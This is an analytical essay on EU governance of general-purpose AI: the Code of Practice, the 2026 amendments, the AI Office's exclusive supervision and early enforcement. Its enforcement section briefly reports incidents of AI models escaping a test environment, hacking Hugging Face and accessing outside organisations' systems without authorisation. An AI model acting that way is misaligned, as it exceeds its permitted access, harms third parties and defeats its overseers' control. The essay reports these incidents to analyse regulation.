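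In a second case, a member of Parliament complained that the Code exempts providers, in certain circumstances, from the Act's requirement to keep information about their models' energy consumption up to date. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* dates the European Ombudsman's inquiry to 19 February 2026. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission had answered that it could only judge the Code as a whole, not amend it. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* later described the inquiry as ongoing. On the Commission's view, a small gap will usually survive, because nobody would reject an entire code over one provision on energy. A provider that relied on the gap could still be in breach of the Act, because the gap does not change the law.

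### What changed in July 2026

The AI Omnibus ended approval of codes by implementing act, which cost member states a committee vote, and also removed their share in assessing codes. Under the old Article 56(6), the AI Office and the AI Board jointly assessed codes and published their assessment. Now the Commission assesses them alone, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

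Recital 41 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Such a presumption would require the Commission to treat a company following the Code as compliant until someone proved otherwise. Ebers had assumed that an approved code would have this effect, but Article 53(4) of the original Act already reserved the presumption for harmonised standards, while letting providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. This weakens his argument that the Code would become part of EU law in the way that standards do. His objections to the drafting process and to particular duties do not depend on that assumption.

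The Code's legal effect is limited but still considerable. Article 53(4) requires companies that do not adhere to an "approved" code or follow a standard to show that they comply by other adequate means. The AI Omnibus abolished the approval procedure but left the word "approved" in place, and recital 41 treats a positive assessment as enough. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a paper from Parliament's research service, describes the Code as key to the Act's implementation.

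France opposed the amendment for this reason. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), it expressed "a strong reservation" and argued that only an implementing act guaranteed member states effective control, and that the AI Board could not offer the same oversight. Estonia, commenting on a parallel provision about codes for labelling AI-generated content, asked who was responsible for drawing up codes if the Commission was not.

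The Commission can no longer give a code general validity, but it lost little in practice. It had never used that power for this Code, and its opinion of August 2025 needed no committee vote. It handled the labelling code in the same way on 8 July 2026, before the AI Omnibus took effect, and the Board endorsed that assessment a day later, as Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reported. The Board's opinion can influence the Commission's assessment only if it comes first.

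France somewhat overstated what member states gave up. The committee could have blocked an approval only by a qualified majority, and the Commission could avoid the committee by not seeking approval. The loss of judicial review may matter more. A company that met the conditions for bringing a case could have asked the EU courts to annul an implementing act, whereas an opinion on a voluntary code is much harder to challenge.

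The Commission still has the stronger power to impose common rules by implementing act. Article 56(9), as euaiact.com's *Article 56* reproduces it after the amendment, allows this if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The rules would bind Meta as well as the signatories. Neither condition holds now, because the Code was ready in time and the Commission judged it adequate. But the Commission must keep evaluating the Code, and the AI Office plans to review it at least every two years. The deadline seems to apply only to the first condition, so the Commission could probably still impose rules if the AI Office later found the Code inadequate. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, this gives the Commission leverage over companies that resist changes to the Code. The member states' committee would still vote on the rules.

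### Harmonised standards and common specifications

*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop technical standards. These bodies are mainly CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards organisations. The Commission requests a standard, their experts write it, and the Commission checks it before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

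In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, decided in 2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a European standard for stone used in construction because the standard was part of EU law. Private experts had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, supervised its development and published the reference that gave it legal effect. The Irish Supreme Court had referred the question in a case where a builder sued a stone supplier after pyrite in the stone under a Dublin building cracked its floors and ceilings.

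In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, decided in 2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright, since standards bodies earn money by selling standards. The Court held that people must be able to see the law that applies to them, and that this public interest outweighed the reasons for refusing. Anyone can read the Code of Practice free of charge, which is not true of many standards.

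Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself if standards are missing or inadequate, for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. It must first ask the standards bodies for a standard. It can then act if they refuse, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that departs from the request or does not sufficiently address fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard is in place or expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A company may use its own solution instead if it can show that it is at least equivalent.

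| Route | Who writes the text | Who can stop or contest it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Experts chosen by the AI Office | No veto; AI Board gives an opinion | Accepted way to show compliance |
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | Commission can withhold the reference; Parliament or a member state can object | Presumption of conformity |
| Common specifications | Commission | Committee of member states; EU courts | Presumption of conformity |
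| Common rules under Article 56(9) | Commission | Committee of member states; EU courts | Binding on all providers |

Parliament has a clearer formal role in standards than in the Code. Under the regulation on standardisation, it can object that a harmonised standard does not meet the legal requirements, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. But standards committees rely heavily on experts whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies. The European Ombudsman is also examining the standards route in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory about how the Commission oversees the standards bodies working on AI. Common specifications have the clearest line of responsibility, because the Commission writes them, member states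 vote and courts can annul them.

Standards are also slow to develop. Delays to those for high-risk AI systems were one reason why Parliament and the Council postponed the main duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and, for some, August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, with the Code in place of a standard. In April 2025, Ebers described work on standards for these models as early and mostly informal. No harmonised standard for them appears to have been published in the Official Journal since, and the new requests for standards that the AI Omnibus requires concern high-risk systems. The Commission does not appear to have formally requested a standard for general-purpose models either. Until it does, it cannot use Article 41 to write specifications for them.

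## The 2026 amendments and the AI Office inside the Commission

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, most of which did not yet apply. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models already applied, but the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due in August 2026 and August 2027. The Commission argued that companies could not prepare in time because technical standards were late and many countries had not appointed their supervisory authorities.

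The Commission consulted quickly. Its main call for evidence on its plans for digital law ran for four weeks and drew 513 responses, and the proposal followed five weeks later. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment. In the proposal's explanatory text, it described the changes as "technical in nature" and said it saw no policy options that it could usefully compare. The European Parliament's research service pointed out in March 2026 that the Commission's own guidance requires an assessment whenever it has a choice between options.

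The reactions suggest that the Commission did have a choice. Telecoms companies wanted the high-risk rules to wait until a year after the standards were ready. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, preferred fixed dates. Civil society groups and trade unions had asked the Commission not to reopen the Act, and the consumer organisation BEUC thought the changes went far beyond targeted fixes. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Removing that duty was hardly a technical change, and it accounted for more than half of what the Commission hoped to save companies, about €223 million of €430 million a year.

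### What Parliament and the Council changed

Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, depending on the type of system. Without that confirmation, the rules would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council removed the Commission's role and fixed those two dates.

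This shows that they can take a discretionary power away from the Commission, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted to restrain the Commission. They fixed the latest dates the Commission had proposed, so companies got the longest delay on offer. Ireland, for instance, supported fixed dates because they gave companies legal certainty.

The Commission had proposed that it would define the AI Office's enforcement powers over AI systems, including the power to impose penalties, through an implementing act, which Parliament cannot veto. The adopted law instead sets out the main powers in a new Article 75a. During the negotiations, Estonia objected even to a remaining clause that would have let the Commission specify the powers further. It argued that investigative powers and penalties are essential elements, which only lawmakers may decide.

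Parliament and the Council also kept a weaker version of companies' duty to support AI literacy. However, they were amending a proposal that needed their votes to become law, unlike delegated acts or guidelines. The same law also gave the Commission a new power to specify, through delegated acts, where high-risk AI in regulated products can be exempt from some of the Act's requirements because other EU laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission must adopt these acts by August 2027.

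### Exclusive supervision under Article 75

The Commission already had sole charge of general-purpose models. The new Article 75 also gives the AI Office sole charge of many AI systems built on them, namely those whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model. The article also covers AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

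For example, the AI Office supervises ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. If a Spanish company uses an OpenAI model to build a recruitment tool, the Spanish authorities supervise the tool and the AI Office supervises only the model.

There are four exceptions for systems built on the provider's own model:

- AI related to products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices
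- AI for critical infrastructure
- AI provided by police forces, border authorities or regulated financial institutions
- AI used in the administration of justice

Businesses and public bodies that only use a system stay under national supervision, unless they belong to the same group as its provider.

Before the Office restricts or recalls a system, it must notify the national authority for that market, but it does not need the authority's consent. A national authority that suspects a breach can send the Office a reasoned request. Under the adopted EU text, the Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying that it will use its powers or explaining why it will not. If the Office declines, the national authority cannot take over the case, because the Office's competence is exclusive.

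The case for this arrangement is that one supervisor can examine a model and the product built on it together. National supervision was also starting slowly. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight had done so, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

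### What governments objected to

Twenty-one governments commented on a draft of the amendments in February 2026, and the Council of the EU collected the comments, many of which were preliminary. Only France objected to ending the formal approval of codes under Article 56, but Article 75 drew far more criticism.

| Government | Comment on Article 75 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Strongly opposed; wanted policing, migration, courts and the Act's bans left to national authorities | Excludes police, border and court systems, but not the bans |
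| Czechia, Italy | Wanted a clear meaning for "undertaking", the term for companies in the same group | Adds no definition to the Act's list |
| Estonia | Called exclusive competence legally questionable; wanted it only for cross-border cases | No such limit |
| Germany | Supported it for large platforms and makers of systemic-risk models; sceptical of going further, especially in finance | Excludes regulated financial institutions, but covers makers of all general-purpose models |
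| Ireland | Wanted the Office to act on large platforms only if the home country had not | No such limit |
| Netherlands | Wanted users of AI systems left out; feared a gap if the Office declined a case | Leaves most users out; Office must explain a refusal |
| Poland | Feared a shift of most supervision to EU level and access to public bodies' data | National authority assists when the Office needs such data |
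| Slovakia | Welcomed national involvement; wanted authorities to be able to raise concerns themselves | They can, with a reply within four months |
| Spain | Accepted exclusive competence; worried about the Commission both certifying and policing systems | Outside bodies must carry out the certification tests |
| Sweden | Supported parts; wanted a right to refuse burdensome requests for help | Authorities must assist the Office |

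France reserved its position on Article 75, and Finland was still studying the Dutch concerns. Malta and Portugal asked for clearer limits on how the Office would work with national authorities.

Governments objected to losing their own enforcement powers, but not to the Commission's power to change the compute threshold. Only France appears to have brought up the threshold. It proposed writing a higher figure, 10^26 FLOP, into the Act, arguing that the existing one imposed heavy duties on models with no proven systemic risk. Parliament and the Council did not take up the proposal.

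This limits what critics of delegation can conclude from the governments' comments. Most governments defended national authorities, which already had staff and responsibilities to lose. No individual government had ever held the threshold power. Their silence about it may mean that they trusted the Commission with it, or only that they had more pressing concerns in a negotiation about something else.

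### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They range from requesting information and evaluating models to restricting and recalling them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The limit is the higher of the two, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

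The powers took effect shortly after a serious incident. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The more usual complaint is that the Commission has too much power. Benifei's criticism was a little unfair because the Office could not yet compel answers or impose fines. But he had reason to ask why the EU first heard of the incident from a blog post, since providers of systemic-risk models had been required to report serious incidents since August 2025.

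The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests suggested that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. It asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their additional duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on others' models.

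More than 30 providers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The questions covered the safety of the most advanced models, as well as copyright and transparency, particularly for companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office or had not published summaries of their training content.

On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies that it was "high time" to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

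In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

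It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) both reported doubts among lawyers about how far it reaches. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. The exemption should help a company less if the same model was already on sale in the EU, because the company would then have to assess the model's risks and keep it secure. In September, the Commission would not say which of the models were available in the EU. It will have to decide whether the Act covers the incidents before it can fine a company, which could then ask the EU courts to rule on the question.

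The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model so far. Four months is too short to conclude that it is too timid, since its competition cases often take years. Understaffing is a more concrete concern. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July. That is about one person for each provider that received a request, though other parts of the Office also work on enforcement. The Commission estimated that the new tasks in its proposal would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. Parliament and the Council added a promise of "adequate resources" to the Act, but the money still depends on the annual budget.

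The Commission has also drafted procedural rules for the Office's cases against AI systems under Article 75. The rules do not cover cases about models. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the draft's time limits for bringing cases and its safeguards for access to the case file in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. It also asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

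### Whether an independent agency would be better

In June 2023 Parliament voted to make the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The Office would mainly have advised and coordinated, and could not have fined a company like OpenAI. National authorities would have done most of the enforcement. The final law kept the name but put the Office inside the Commission and gave the Commission the power to fine.

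Austria returned to the question in its comments of February 2026, arguing that police and courts should not come under an EU authority that "cannot by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". It also wanted the AI Office to meet the standards of independence and resources that the Act sets for national authorities. Parliament and the Council left that requirement out of the adopted paragraph on the Office's powers.

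The EU treaties require commissioners to be independent of national governments, but they do not separate the Commission's enforcement work from its other aims. The Commission also negotiates trade deals and wants Europe to become what its amending proposal calls "the AI continent". A decision to recall an American model could come before all 27 commissioners, including those responsible for trade and industry. In September 2025 the Commission held back a competition fine against Google, reportedly because its trade commissioner feared the effect on talks with the United States, but it fined the company €2.95 billion a few days later.

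Pressure can also come from European industry. The department that enforces the rules on models also promotes European AI, so it may find it awkward to act against a European developer. An agency would face some of this pressure too, since it would depend on the same companies for information and perhaps for recruits, but it would have no trade deal or industrial strategy to protect.

Defenders of the present design argue that the Commission is accountable to Parliament, which can question commissioners in public and remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. Removal is far too drastic a response to one bad decision about a model, but elected politicians would find an independent agency even harder to correct. The Commission can also act quickly. It sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began, whereas a new agency would need its own law, budget and headquarters.

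The *Meroni* judgment, which forbids delegating wide discretion to outside bodies, also limits what an agency could do. An agency could request documents and test models with little difficulty. The financial markets authority in the *Short Selling* case already fines credit rating agencies, using a detailed list of breaches and amounts. An AI agency could probably do the same for clear failures, such as not publishing a summary of training content. Power to decide whether a company had done enough to protect "society as a whole" would be harder to justify, because the Act gives courts so little to check such a decision against. The agency also could not take over changing the compute threshold, since Article 290 allows lawmakers to delegate such changes only to the Commission.

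Palumbo's argument that choices about systemic risk are political makes this harder still. If he is right, moving those choices to an agency would take them further from elected politicians. An agency's independence is most useful for establishing facts, such as whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, and less useful for deciding how much risk the public should accept.

The EU already divides work between an agency and the Commission when banks fail. The Single Resolution Board draws up a rescue plan, and the Commission has 24 hours to endorse it or object to its discretionary elements. An AI agency could similarly test models, publish its findings and recommend measures, while the Commission would decide whether to restrict or recall a model. The Commission could still reject a recommendation for trade reasons, but the agency's contrary findings would already be public.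 This seems more realistic than full independence because it would fit within *Meroni* without requiring lawmakers to define every acceptable risk in advance.
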